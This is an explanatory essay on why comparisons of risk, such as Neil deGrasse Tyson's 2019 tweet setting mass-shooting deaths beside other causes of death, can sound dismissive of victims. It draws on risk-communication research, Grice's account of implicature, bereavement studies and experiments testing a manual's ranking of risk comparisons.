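# Why Comparing Risks Can Sound Like Dismissing Victims

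## What a risk comparison measures and what it leaves out

A risk comparison is a statement that sets the size of one risk beside the size of another. People compare risks when they argue about food additives, power stations or flying, and mostly nobody minds. Some comparisons do make people angry, though. Take two sentences that a careful speaker might say in public:

- "Climate change will do terrible damage, but it is far less likely to wipe out humanity than an engineered pandemic."
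- "The harm that AI systems do today is small next to the harm that much more capable systems could do later."

A risk comparison is a claim about the relative size of risks. A listener who doubts it could ask for the probabilities or the number of people at stake. Often, though, the listener replies that floods are already killing people, or that faulty software has already cost innocent people their benefits, and asks how anyone can say that these people don't matter. The listener has taken a claim about the size of a risk as a claim about the worth of its victims. Most speakers will protest that they never said these people don't matter, and they are right about the literal meaning of their words.

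A risk comparison can be cruel even when it is correct, and people can take no offence at one that is badly wrong. Whether a comparison is correct and why it offends both depend on what the speaker has counted.

### Expected deaths

People who assess risks for a living usually break a risk into two parts, how probable a bad event is and how severe it would be, and multiply them. If they measure severity in deaths, the product is the expected number of deaths:

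expected deaths = probability of the event × deaths if it happens

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that would kill 200 people. The expected toll is 0.01 × 200, or 2 deaths a year. "Expected" is slightly misleading, because 2 is the average over a very long run of years. In 99 years out of 100 nobody dies, and in the remaining year 200 people do. If the plant also has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a smaller accident that kills 5, the expected toll rises by 0.5 to 2.5 deaths a year.

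Very different situations can come out equal on this measure. Sandman (1987), a consultant who advised companies and agencies on how to talk about danger, compared two hazards in a short article, *Risk Communication*. Hazard A kills 50 anonymous people a year, scattered across the country. Hazard B has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some point in the next decade. A tenth of 5,000 is 500, and 500 over ten years is 50 a year, the same as A. Sandman thought the public would probably accept A and would certainly not accept B. Kasperson and colleagues (1988) pointed out that multiplying probability by magnitude assumes society should be indifferent between a frequent small harm and a rare large one whenever the products match. An analyst who treats the two hazards as equal is therefore making a value judgment, which data on accidents cannot settle.

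The same multiplication makes extinction risk look large. In an invented example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, eight times the toll of a hazard certain to kill 100,000. But nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, and if it is really 1 in a million, the expected toll falls to 8,000 and the other hazard ranks higher. The expected tolls also leave out that the 100,000 people are certain to die, while there is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the extinction never happens. A speaker who compares only expected tolls assumes that this difference doesn't matter. That may be right, but a listener can disagree without making an arithmetic error.

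The ranking of risks also depends on the unit. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, a retrospective on twenty years of the field, Fischhoff (1995) noted that hazards can change places when analysts switch from counting premature deaths to counting lost life expectancy, which gives more weight to deaths among the young. For example, one hazard might kill 100 people aged about eighty, each with 8 years left to live, while another kills 20 people aged about twenty, each with 60 years left. The first causes five times as many deaths, but the second causes the loss of more years of life (1,200 compared with 800).

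In American coal mining, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell steadily over a period when accidental deaths per thousand miners rose. The two rates could move in opposite directions because each miner was producing more coal. A mine owner who wanted to show progress could truthfully cite deaths per ton, while a union could truthfully cite deaths per miner.

Expected deaths are a narrow measure of harm. A wrongful arrest counts as zero, and so does losing a home or losing a job to a biased hiring system. This matters for the second of the opening sentences because much of the damage people attribute to present AI systems isn't fatal, so measuring it in deaths understates it before any comparison is made.

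### Scale, priorities and acceptance

People use risk comparisons in at least three ways, which *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) distinguishes. The most modest use is to give perspective. Hardly anyone has a feel for a chance of 0.23 in a million, and comparing it with a familiar risk gives a sense of its scale. Used this way, the comparison carries no advice about what to do.

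People also compare risks to set priorities, arguing that the bigger risk should come first. That conclusion depends on what can be done about each risk. Suppose one danger kills 1,000 people a year and a million pounds of prevention would save 5 of them, while another kills 100 a year and the same million would save 50. The money is better spent on the second danger, even though the first is ten times larger. Speakers and listeners can easily mistake a correct ranking by size for a ranking by urgency.

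The most ambitious use of a risk comparison is to argue that people should accept a risk because they already accept a larger one. Slovic and colleagues thought this argument flawed because acceptability depends on much more than probabilities and expected deaths. Fischhoff argued that people can sensibly take large risks that bring large benefits and refuse small risks that bring none. A patient can agree to an operation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them and object to a storage tank next door that adds a one-in-a-million chance of death without being inconsistent, because the operation might save their life and the tank does nothing for them. Fischhoff also noted that the argument usually comes from someone promoting a technology, who tells the public that its risks are no greater than those of something they already do and asks why they won't accept it.

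The same sentence can serve any of these purposes. A lecturer might say "Climate change is less likely to wipe out humanity than a pandemic" to give a sense of scale. From a foundation deciding where its grants go, it is a claim about priorities, whether or not anyone says so. From an oil company, it would sound like a reason to put up with warming. Listeners have to work out the purpose from the setting, but speakers can make that easier. Slovic and colleagues regarded it as critical whether a message states that its only purpose is to put a risk in context, and in their view many comparisons of unrelated risks do not.

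### From Starr to the "kindergarten of risk"

People have compared unrelated risks in public since the 1960s, and much of this practice started with radiation. In 1965 F. D. Sowby argued in the journal *Health Physics* that people could not tell whether they were responding sensibly to radiation until they compared it with other risks of life. Sowby wrote, for example, that an hour on a motorcycle is about as dangerous as an hour of being 75 years old.

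In *Science* in 1969, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to develop a quantitative method for weighing technological risk, modeled on economics. He attributed about four deaths a year to each million-kilowatt conventional power station. Because society had lived with that toll, he treated it as a balance people had already struck between the harms and benefits of electricity, and used it as a standard for judging nuclear power. His argument assumes that people who put up with a risk have in some sense agreed to it, but they may not have known about it or may have had no way to refuse.

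By the late 1970s, researchers had compiled long lists of risks. Richard Wilson listed activities that each add one chance in a million of dying: smoking 1.4 cigarettes, cycling ten miles, spending an hour in a coal mine, living for two days in New York or Boston. Bernard Cohen and I-Sing Lee ranked causes of death by how much they shorten the average life of the people exposed, from 2,250 days for men who smoke, through 1,100 for coal miners, down to 6 for coffee. Such lists give a fairly good sense of scale. But Cohen and Lee also proposed that their ranking should roughly be "society's order of priorities". That doesn't follow, because the ranking doesn't show how much of the lost life could be saved, or at what cost.

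Both lists came out in 1979, a year after similar comparisons had caused two public rows. In the spring of 1978, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board published a report by Herbert Inhaber that compared the health risks to workers and the public from different ways of producing energy. In *The Arithmetic of Risk*, Dobell describes the controversy as immediate, heated and not always enlightened. The report went through two revisions that year, and the board considered a third but never published it.

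On 23 November 1978, Victor Rothschild, a British scientist and peer who had run the government's policy think tank, gave the BBC's Richard Dimbleby Lecture, which the BBC also published in revised form as a booklet, *Risk* (1978). He argued that there is no point in panicking about the risks of life until you have compared the ones that worry you with the ones that don't but perhaps should. "Rothschild's numerate arrogance", a hostile editorial in the journal *Nature*, responded by calling such comparisons "the kindergarten of risk".

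The title uses "arrogance" to criticize the speaker, while "numerate" accepts that the speaker can count. Twelve years later, Slovic and colleagues, who had many objections of their own, allowed that such criticism might have been misplaced where people frame a comparison carefully. They still wanted more testing before anyone revived the practice, and they expected comparisons of unrelated risks to be received worse in more hostile settings.

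### What else people mean by "risk"

Public ignorance only partly explains public resistance, though experts had tended to rely on that explanation. When psychologists asked people to estimate how many others die of various causes, people greatly overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as homicide, accidents and natural disasters, and underestimated deaths from less dramatic causes such as asthma and diabetes. But Fischhoff recalls that one of the earliest findings in the field was that experts and laypeople might agree on how many people a technology kills in an average year and still disagree on how risky it is.

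Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and others asked people, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to judge how risky 30 hazards were. Participants also rated each hazard on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary, whether the person exposed could control it, whether it was familiar, whether people dreaded it, and whether it could kill many people at once. Lay judgments of risk closely followed the ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, while experts' judgments closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic and dreaded. They rated X-rays much more mildly, though these also involve radiation.

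Sandman turned these results into a formula that defines risk as the sum of "hazard", the expected death rate, and "outrage", which covers everything else. Outrage here means features of the situation, such as coercion or unfairness, that tend to make people angry. *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (1991), Sandman's checklist for practitioners, adds features of whoever is in charge, including whether people can trust them and whether they respond to complaints. Officials had been puzzled that millions of people worried deeply about toxic waste but never tested their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Sandman was nearly certain that radon killed more Americans each year than all the toxic-waste sites on the federal clean-up programme combined. The formula explains the pattern, because radon occurs naturally and people have no one to be angry with.

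The addition isn't literal, since hazard is measured in deaths per year and outrage has no unit. More seriously, the outrage list mixes factors that deserve different treatment. Sandman insisted that these factors are part of what people mean by risk and don't distort it, and he repeated in *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage* (1991) that hazard and outrage are both legitimate. That seems right for consent and fairness, because imposing a danger on someone is worse than letting them choose it, even at the same death rate. It is much less convincing for memorability. A famous accident makes a danger easier to picture, but it's hard to see why that alone should make the danger matter more.

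One item on the list, "morality", closely resembles the puzzle about the two opening sentences. Sandman asks the reader to imagine a police chief who insists that an occasional child-molester is an "acceptable risk". The chief might be right that no police force can bring the number to zero, but the remark is still appalling, and better statistics would not make it acceptable. Sandman later criticized the worst examples in Covello, Slovic and Sandman's *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, for much the same reason: they compare something outrageous with something that outrages nobody on hazard alone.

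### The AI case, and what anger can mean

The sentence about AI is part of a dispute between two overlapping research communities. AI safety has historically focused on severe risks from advanced systems, such as humans losing control of them, and AI ethics on injustice and harm from systems already in use. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could survive such a loss but never recover, for instance under a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Present AI harms are those that AI systems already cause, including discrimination, surveillance, and harm to vulnerable users. Many researchers work on both. Some harms fit neither category, since many future harms from AI would be far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

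Outrage alone doesn't explain why that sentence stings. Present AI harms are often involuntary and unfair, but extinction caused by a machine that someone else built would be too, and it would also be exotic, dreaded and catastrophic. By Sandman's checklist, people should be at least as outraged by extinction as by present harms. The checklist helps explain why the public and experts rank dangers differently, but it is much less useful for explaining why someone would hear a ranking as an insult to the people harmed by the lower-ranked dangers.

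A listener who feels insulted may have misread the speaker, since someone who says that climate change is unlikely to end humanity may also want to spend far more on flood defences. But the listener may be right, because some speakers do want the money moved elsewhere, or do care less about the people at risk from floods, and listeners can pick that up. Sometimes the two understand each other and disagree about values. They may disagree about whether a tiny chance of losing everyone should outweigh the certain deaths of some, or whether the countries that caused most of the warming owe its victims something regardless of how the death tolls compare. Better wording can fix a misreading but can't do much about the other two problems, and a speaker who treats every angry listener as confused will make both worse.

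## How listeners get from "smaller" to "does not matter"

When listeners take "this danger is smaller" to mean "its victims don't matter", they are using the same reasoning that lets people understand hints. That reasoning is often sound, so "but I never said that" is a weak reply.

### Saying and implying

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher of language Paul Grice described how people can mean more than they say. In one of his examples, someone asks how a friend who now works in a bank is getting on, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker seems to be suggesting something beyond the literal claim, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Grice called this kind of suggested meaning an implicature.

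Listeners can work out implicatures because they assume that speakers are cooperating. Grice expressed this assumption as a set of maxims: say as much as the conversation requires and no more, say only what you believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners usually look for a further thought that would make it sensible. If the speaker could expect them to find that thought, they take the speaker to mean it. For example, a driver who has run out of petrol and hears "There is a garage round the corner" understands that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the remark would be useless.

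Now suppose that 30 people have died in a fire, and at the vigil someone remarks that 100 people a day die on the country's roads. A listener could reason like this:

1. We are talking about the people who died in the fire.
2. The speaker has brought up road deaths, which nobody asked about.
3. The speaker presumably has a point, so the number must bear on our mourning.
4. What the number adds is that more people died elsewhere and we aren't mourning them.
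5. That would be worth saying here if the speaker thinks our mourning is out of proportion.
6. The speaker can see that we will think this, and has done nothing to stop us.
7. So the speaker means that we are mourning too much.

Step 5 has a gap. If people mourn 30 deaths and ignore 100, they could correct the mismatch by mourning the fire less or by caring more about the roads. A road-safety campaigner would probably mean that people should care more about the roads. Grice held that when several thoughts would each make a remark sensible, the implicature is indeterminate between them. But a vigil is an odd place to campaign for road safety, so listeners more easily reach the unkind reading, that they should mourn the fire less.

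To conclude "these people don't matter" from "you are mourning too much", listeners must also assume that the proper amount of grief measures what the dead were worth. Mourners may well feel something like this, but the speaker doesn't have to. An uncle who tells a widow to stop crying may have loved her husband. So listeners are often right to think the speaker is telling them they're overreacting, but they have much less reason to conclude that the speaker thinks the dead don't matter.

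Grice was reconstructing how listeners could reason their way to an implicature, and he had no experiments on whether they do. He thought people might grasp an implicature intuitively, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later theorists have modified his principles or replaced them with one about efficient communication. That probably makes little difference here, since any listener who wonders why the speaker mentioned road deaths will reach much the same conclusion.

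### Neil deGrasse Tyson's tweet

On 3 and 4 August 2019, gunmen killed at least 29 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, and in an entertainment district in Dayton, Ohio. On 4 August, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson tweeted to his millions of followers that the country had "horrifically lost 34 people to mass shootings" in 48 hours. He then listed how many people "we also lose" to five other causes in an average 48 hours, and finished, "Often our emotions respond more to spectacle than to data."

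McCarthy (2019) checked the five figures for a fact-checking site in *Checking out Neil deGrasse Tyson’s comparison of mass shootings* and judged them roughly accurate overall.

| Cause of death | Tyson's figure for 48 hours | What McCarthy found |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 500 | About 537, from a 1999 estimate; some later estimates are much higher, and researchers dispute them |
| Flu | 300 | 305, including pneumonia |
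| Suicide | 250 | 258 |
| Car accidents | 200 | 203 to 212 |
| Homicide by handgun | 40 | 39 |

The medical figure is the least reliable. A blog post, Science Enthusiast's *Neil deGrasse Tyson gives non-apology apology for his mass shootings tweet*, uses an estimate of 5,200 deaths a year instead, or about 28 in 48 hours, which is fewer than Tyson's figure for the shootings. Tyson also split gun violence across three lines, which matters to someone who sees it as one problem. He counted only handgun murders, while the FBI's figure for murders with any firearm works out at about 60 in 48 hours, and guns account for about half of all suicides. Shannon Watts, a gun-control activist, replied that more than 200 Americans had died from gun violence over the same 48 hours. Still, none of this overturns his basic claim that several other causes kill more people than mass shootings do.

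The tweet drew nearly 82,000 replies, most of them negative. Journalists chose the ones that became well known, so they don't show how common each complaint was, but they do show that people objected to different things. Some clearly took the tweet to mean that the deaths didn't matter. One wrote that Tyson was "explaining why deaths from white supremacists weren't a big deal using math". CNN's *Neil deGrasse Tyson is facing backlash after tweeting about shooting deaths* (2019) reported that many people felt he was downplaying gun violence.

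Other replies questioned the comparison itself. McCarthy quotes one user who said that no one person had caused 500 medical errors, and another who wrote that the flu doesn't target people by race. TheWrap (2019) reprinted a reply saying that the country was working to prevent the other causes of death on Tyson's list (medical errors, flu, suicide and car accidents) but doing nothing about mass shootings. That is exaggerated, but it's a good objection because it requires no guess about Tyson's feelings and because a list of death tolls can't show where effort is missing.

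Tyson apologised on Facebook the next day. The Hill's *Neil deGrasse Tyson apologizes after backlash over mass shooting tweet* (2019) quotes him as saying that he had wanted to offer objectively true information that he believed would help anyone trying to save lives. He said he had learned that information can be "true but unhelpful", especially while many people are in shock, and he apologised for not knowing in advance what effect the tweet could have. Katie Mack, a fellow astrophysicist, answered that this wasn't really an apology if he was sorry only for failing to predict that people would be upset.

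Mack had a point, because Tyson addressed the effect of the tweet but said little about what readers had taken him to mean. His Facebook post did state the implication he had in mind, that more common causes of death trigger milder responses. That psychological claim is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether people were feeling too much about the shootings or too little about the other causes of death.

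Quillette's *Preventable Deaths and the Need for Data-Driven Journalism* (2019) defended Tyson by saying he aimed to provide context, and some Twitter users thought it foolish to take offence at something objectively true. Grice's account shows what is wrong with that defence. A speaker can say something true while implying something false, or something true but insulting. It may be accurate to say that the friend at the bank hasn't been to prison yet, but the remark still suggests that he might be dishonest. Motherboard went too far the other way by calling Tyson's information meaningless without context. The meaning of the figures was clear, but readers could not see a decent reason for bringing them up that day.

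### Rewriting the tweet

Three rewrites of the tweet help separate the parts that might have caused offence. They are a thought experiment, not evidence of how real readers would react.

- **Change the timing.** Suppose Tyson had posted the same figures in a quiet week months later, describing the shootings as something that happened "one weekend last August". Bereaved families might still have hated it. Most other readers would probably have seen a familiar point about how people misjudge risks, since few of them would have been in shock.
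- **Remove the list.** The tweet would then say that the country had horrifically lost 34 people and that emotions often respond more to spectacle than to data. This is arguably worse than the original, because it calls a massacre a spectacle and gives no reason for doing so.
- **Remove the closing line.** A bare list of death tolls on the day after a massacre still invites the reasoning about the vigil. But it leaves room for the kinder reading, that the country should take these other deaths just as seriously, and the words "we also lose" even lean that way.

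If these guesses are right, the list itself did less damage than its placement, after a recent massacre and before a remark about other people's emotions. The timing made readers connect the numbers to their grief, and the closing line implied that their emotions were what needed correcting. Tyson's word "horrifically" rules out complete indifference, but readers could still hear "you're overreacting", since someone can find an event horrific and think that others are making too much of it.

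An experimenter could check this by showing each version to a different group and asking people what they thought Tyson meant and how offended they were. Offence ratings alone wouldn't show whether the closing line changed what readers inferred or just irritated them.

### Who is accountable for a death

A lecturer in science communication traced the problem to a bad analogy. The items on Tyson's list look alike because they are all causes of death, but he was using them to make a point about how people respond to death. The lecturer argued that when people have no personal tie to the dead, their response usually depends on human accountability, which depends on factors like intention, politics and chance. Accountability for a murder is very different from accountability for a case of flu, so there is little reason to expect people's responses to be proportional to the number of deaths. The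 lecturer also warned that calling these responses illogical risks shaming people for a very human reaction.

This explains the replies about race and about the lone killer. It also helps explain why the comparison hurt. A reader who is angry at a murderer and then hears that flu kills more people may feel that the speaker is treating the murder as bad luck.

Accountability doesn't fully explain the response to the last item on the list, though. Someone is accountable for nearly every one of those 40 handgun homicides, usually someone who meant to kill, yet the country does not stop to mourn the victims. If accountability were the whole explanation, those deaths should provoke about as much grief as the mass shootings did. Something else must matter too, perhaps the number of people who died at once or the racist motive in El Paso, and "spectacle" is a reasonable word for part of it. Tyson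 could have made a stronger case from the handgun figure alone, and readers would have found it much harder to accuse him of playing down gun violence.

### Comfort that makes a loss smaller

Research on bereavement gives some evidence about how people take remarks that make a loss seem smaller. Researchers grade comforting messages by "person-centredness", or how far each one acknowledges the distressed person's feelings. "You need to move on with your life" scores low, and an offer to listen scores high. *The moderating role of an oxytocin receptor gene polymorphism* uses a questionnaire on unsupportive behaviour that includes a scale for "minimizing". The scale's sample item, that a parent or friend "would feel that I was overreacting", is almost exactly what the listener at the vigil inferred.

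In *Relationships between Bereavement Support Strategies and Empathy Dimensions*, Rajić, Genc and Batić-Očovaj (2023) asked 271 people, mostly women and mostly highly educated, to rate how comforting 54 sentences would be to a grieving person, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Offers of company and practical help averaged 2.94, while sentences that minimise feelings, such as "Life goes on", averaged 1.89. None of the 54 sentences is about other people having it worse. The nearest are remarks like "At least he had a fulfilled life", so the low ratings are only indirect evidence about comparisons.

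For *Consoling the Bereaved*, Calderwood and Alberton (2022) interviewed 20 parents whose children had died and 11 people who provide services to the bereaved. All of them brought up "stupid" or "insensitive" things that people say. Some of the parents' examples were comparisons, such as when someone who had lost a mother claimed to know what they were going through. The remark was badly received even though the speaker treated the two losses as alike and hadn't suggested that the child's death was the smaller one. The parents also recognised that people meant well. This is a problem for an account that rests entirely on implicature, because a remark can hurt even when the listener draws no unkind conclusion about the speaker's intentions.

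Some of the hurt may come from feeling that the speaker is giving orders. Psychologists call the urge to resist when someone seems to be restricting your freedom "reactance". *The Role of Person-Centered Messages, Parallel Disclosures, and Reactance* reports two experiments on support after the death of a parent, in which messages low in person-centredness produced more reactance than moderately person-centred ones and provided worse support. In *How the comforting process fails*, 325 married adults evaluated a message of support after a marital disagreement, and those who found it domineering or badly argued tended to show more reactance. Motherboard similarly complained that Tyson was telling people not to feel what they felt.

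Minimising doesn't always offend. The British Psychological Society describes data from nearly 300 schoolchildren who rated six things a friend might say after an academic setback or a rejection from a group picnic, including remarks that played down the problem. The children barely agreed on which remarks were supportive. These were minor setbacks and remarks from friends, so the findings may not apply to a celebrity tweeting about murders. People also console themselves by thinking of others who are worse off, which psychologists call downward comparison. A widow might find some comfort in saying "at least it was quick", then resent the same words from a neighbour, who has no standing to tell her how to feel.

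### Comparisons that excuse harm

Listeners have another reason to be suspicious, because people who have done harm also use comparisons. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm without condemning themselves. One method is "advantageous comparison", in which wrongdoers compare their conduct with something worse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a University of Texas teaching page, gives the example "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do." The sentence may be true, and it has the form of an ordinary risk comparison. It works as an excuse because the speaker is responsible for the smaller harm, and the number of smoking deaths has no bearing on whether the company should fix its product.

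Tyson wasn't excusing anything he had done, but opponents of new gun laws could have used his list, and many of his readers were already furious at politicians for failing to act. The speaker's position also matters when someone calls the present harms of AI small compared with the harms that may come later. A researcher with nothing to gain may just be giving an estimate, but the same claim sounds like an excuse when it comes from a company whose faulty software has caused people to lose their benefits.

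Whataboutism is closely related: someone accused of wrongdoing replies by pointing to misconduct elsewhere, usually the accuser's. The *Science Enthusiast* post applied the word to Tyson's tweet a little loosely, since nobody had accused Tyson of anything.

In 2021 political scientists ran a survey experiment with 2,452 American adults to test whether whataboutism works. Participants read invented news stories, set in 2027, in which Russia, Turkey or Germany had secretly funded a candidate in a French election or had mistreated refugees. In each story the US government criticised the country and threatened to punish it, and the accused government declined to comment, denied the charge, or pointed to American misconduct. Compared with no comment, a reply that cited recent and similar American misconduct lowered approval of the US response by 18 percentage points and support for sanctions by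 10. Citing similar misconduct from many decades earlier lowered them by 13 and 9 points. Citing unrelated misconduct, the torture of terrorism suspects, lowered approval by only 7 points and didn't clearly change support for sanctions. The tactic worked about as well for Russia as for Germany, which surprised the researchers.

A second experiment in 2022, with 3,200 people, tested whether the US government could repair the damage by responding. In the election story, none of its responses made a clear difference. In the refugee story, admitting fault and describing reforms won back 11 points of approval, and pointing to America's wider record on refugees won back 8.

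These results give listeners some reason for suspicion, since a comparison can weaken support for acting against a wrong. They also fit Grice's account in one respect, because the replies had less effect when the American misconduct was less relevant. But the replies worked mainly by raising doubts about whether the American criticism was sincere, and people who compare death tolls aren't normally accusing anyone of hypocrisy. The researchers also measured support for criticism and punishment, not whether participants came to care less about the refugees.

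### When the inference is justified

On Grice's account, listeners should infer a further thought only if the remark wouldn't make sense without it. Suppose a journalist asks a scientist whether climate change or an engineered pandemic is more likely to wipe out humanity, and the scientist answers that climate change is much less likely to. The answer is relevant and as informative as the question requires, so the conversation gives listeners no reason to hear contempt for flood victims in it. But if the scientist volunteers the same sentence to people whose town has just flooded, those people have to work out why the scientist said it, and "you're making too much of this" is a fair guess.

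Sometimes the setting turns a comparison into a claim about priorities, as when a foundation is choosing its grants. Listeners can then reasonably take the speaker to mean that the smaller danger should wait. But someone can put people lower on a list and still care about them and pay for their protection. It is much more accurate to call the comparison dismissive if the speaker uses it to argue that nobody needs to do anything. Someone who says that mass shootings kill too few people to justify a new law has dismissed the victims in practice, whatever they feel privately.

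In Grice's account, the speaker and listener must share the relevant background, and each must know that the other has it. That's usually true of two people in a room, but often not of public statements online, where a scientist's answer can circulate without the journalist's question, and a reader who has just lost a home to a flood supplies a different question from their own life. That reader may reason well from what they have and still be wrong about the scientist. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause that rules it out, but only after noticing that listeners might draw it. Someone who talks to millions can't know which of them are grieving on an ordinary day, though on 4 August 2019 Tyson could be fairly sure that a great many were.

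## Experiments on comparisons that argue a risk is acceptable

Unlike Neil deGrasse Tyson, who listed deaths that had already happened, a company that releases a toxic chemical is usually discussing deaths that may never happen, and it compares risks to persuade its neighbours to accept the risk it creates. Specialists in risk communication long expected the crudest of these comparisons to infuriate people, but when researchers tested them, most participants reacted fairly calmly.

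### A ranking drawn from experience

In the late 1980s, new American right-to-know laws forced chemical companies to tell their neighbours much more about what their plants released. The industry's trade association commissioned the 1988 manual for plant managers from Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic. Sandman later recalled that the association most wanted the appendices, which were full of risk statistics. Covello and his colleagues wrote the other chapters to soften the appendices.

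The manual sorted 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks. A comparison ranked low if people were likely to see it as an attempt to decide for them whether the risk was acceptable. The ranking was based on experience, not experiments, and Sandman later described some of the manual's conclusions as "seat-of-the-pants".

Covello and colleagues illustrated the ranks with an imaginary plant in a town of about 3,500 people. It emits ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments. At worst, the emissions would cause 0.007 extra cancers in the town over 70 years, or 2 for every million residents. (The manual introduces this as a yearly figure and then treats it as a 70-year one, a slip that changes the risk by a factor of 70.)

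| Rank | Kinds of comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at another time, against an official standard, or as others estimate it | Emissions are half of what the federal regulator permits |
| 2 | Acting against not acting, alternative solutions, the same risk in other places | The only known substitute would carry 50 times the risk |
| 3 | Average against peak risk, or one cause of a disease against all its causes | About 875 of the 3,500 residents will get cancer anyway, and in 129 out of 130 such towns the plant would add no cases |
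| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, neighbours against workers, other risks from the same plant, another single cause of the same disease | A yearly chest X-ray carries twice the cancer risk |
| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks | Lightning is at least 140 times likelier to kill a resident than the plant is to give them cancer |

In the classic bad example, a manager tells a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than driving to the meeting or smoking a cigarette during the break. According to the manual, the audience would hear that the emissions must be more acceptable than driving or smoking because they are less dangerous, and that people who drive or smoke have given up their right to object to the plant. The manual calls this argument false and predicts that people will resent a manager who merely seems to be making it.

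They thought it at least as bad for the manager to tell an audience of mothers that the emissions are less dangerous than the peanut butter they feed their children. Peanut butter can contain aflatoxin, a natural poison, but few people think of it as risky. The mothers would probably find the manager patronising and not believe the comparison.

The authors didn't forbid minimising comparisons, which make the risk under discussion look small. They advised managers to admit that the company has a stake in persuading people, and not to expect anyone's trust. A manager who had to use an unrelated risk should admit that the two risks are different in kind and say that the only purpose is to put the size of the risk in context.

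### Why a smaller risk can still be unacceptable

The first conclusion in the driving example comes from a short argument with a hidden step:

1. You accept the risk of driving.
2. The plant's emissions are less dangerous than driving.
3. Anyone who accepts a risk should accept every smaller one.
4. So you should accept the emissions.

Managers rarely say step 3 aloud, and it is false. Benefits and alternatives matter as well as risks. The patient who accepts an operation but objects to a storage tank shows why benefits matter. To see why alternatives matter, suppose two plants each expose their neighbours to a 2 in a million risk of cancer. The first could remove the risk with a £500 filter. The second makes the only gas that can sterilise certain surgical instruments, and nobody knows how to capture what leaks out. It would be reasonable to tolerate the second plant and be furious with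 the first, although the risks are identical.

Consent also matters. If someone slips you a drug in your coffee, and the drug has a one in a million chance of killing you, they can't defend themselves by saying you took a bigger risk driving to the café.

Step 3 also fails when small risks add up. Suppose driving carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and a town has twenty factories that each add 1 in 20,000. Every factory passes the test, since each is half as dangerous as driving. Together they add 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the risk of driving.

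The second conclusion is about the audience, not the plant, which is probably why it sounds so insulting. A heavy smoker can object to a neighbour's bonfire, and even if that were inconsistent, the neighbour still wouldn't have permission to fill the smoker's house with smoke.

Comparisons are a fair reply to some objections. If a resident says the plant is the biggest danger their children face, a comparison with road accidents may show this is wrong. If a resident refuses to accept any risk, it's reasonable to point out that nobody lives without risk. But most people who object to a plant can make their case without either claim, by saying that nobody asked them or that the company could easily do better.

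### Testing the ranking

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) gave four diverse groups 14 sample statements from the manual, one for each kind of comparison. Participants imagined that a friend managed the ethylene oxide plant in another town and wanted advice on what to tell residents. They rated the statements on seven measures, such as how clear and how reassuring they were. The ratings did not correlate with the manual's ranking. Slovic and colleagues, two of whom had helped to write the manual, were particularly surprised that participants rated the comparison with unrelated risks relatively favourably.

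Using one statement for each kind of comparison is a weak test, because the manual's sample statements differ in much more than the comparison. One statement in the top rank also describes plans to cut emissions further and includes the manager's home phone number. People who like that statement may be responding to the phone number rather than the comparison.

Roth and colleagues suggested that the statement about unrelated risks did well because it was presented only as context for the risk, not as an argument that the risk was acceptable. That's plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. To test it, researchers would have to give one group the statement with that disclaimer and another group the statement without it.

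Critics and Roth's team also worried that the scenario was too calm, since people might approve a statement for a friend to use in another town but hate it when a stranger used it in their own. Johnson (2003), in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?*, tested this with over 200 New Jersey residents. Some read the original scenario, and others read one in which their own town was in conflict over the factory and they didn't know its manager. Neither scenario produced ratings that matched the manual's ranking. The ranking did no better among participants who said the scenario made them angry or who lived near industry. More than half of the ratings were positive, and participants disagreed so widely about which statements were best that no single ranking could have suited them all.

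These experiments arguably don't test the fault the manual treats as most serious, which is telling people what they should accept. Johnson tested that directly in *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (2004), in which 303 New Jersey residents rated revised versions of ten of the comparisons. For some readers, each comparison ended with the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." Adding this sentence didn't lower the ratings. In *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (2003), a summary of the whole research programme for the state's environment department, Johnson reported that it increased trust in the person making the comparison.

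Readers who never saw the sentence were just as likely to think that the manager was trying to persuade them to accept the risk, which may explain why it did so little harm. A factory manager who compares risks has an obvious motive, so readers infer the conclusion themselves, much as Grice's account would predict. Stating it tells them nothing new and may at least seem honest. It is therefore less likely that the unrelated comparison in Roth's experiment did well merely because it left the conclusion out, though clearly stating a more modest purpose might still work better than stating none.

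One result in the 2004 experiment did agree with the manual. People who read about a town in conflict and also saw the acceptability claim found the factory's risk less acceptable than people who read the calm version. But the groups differed in whether the town was in conflict, and possibly also in whether they saw the claim, so the result doesn't show that the claim caused the difference.

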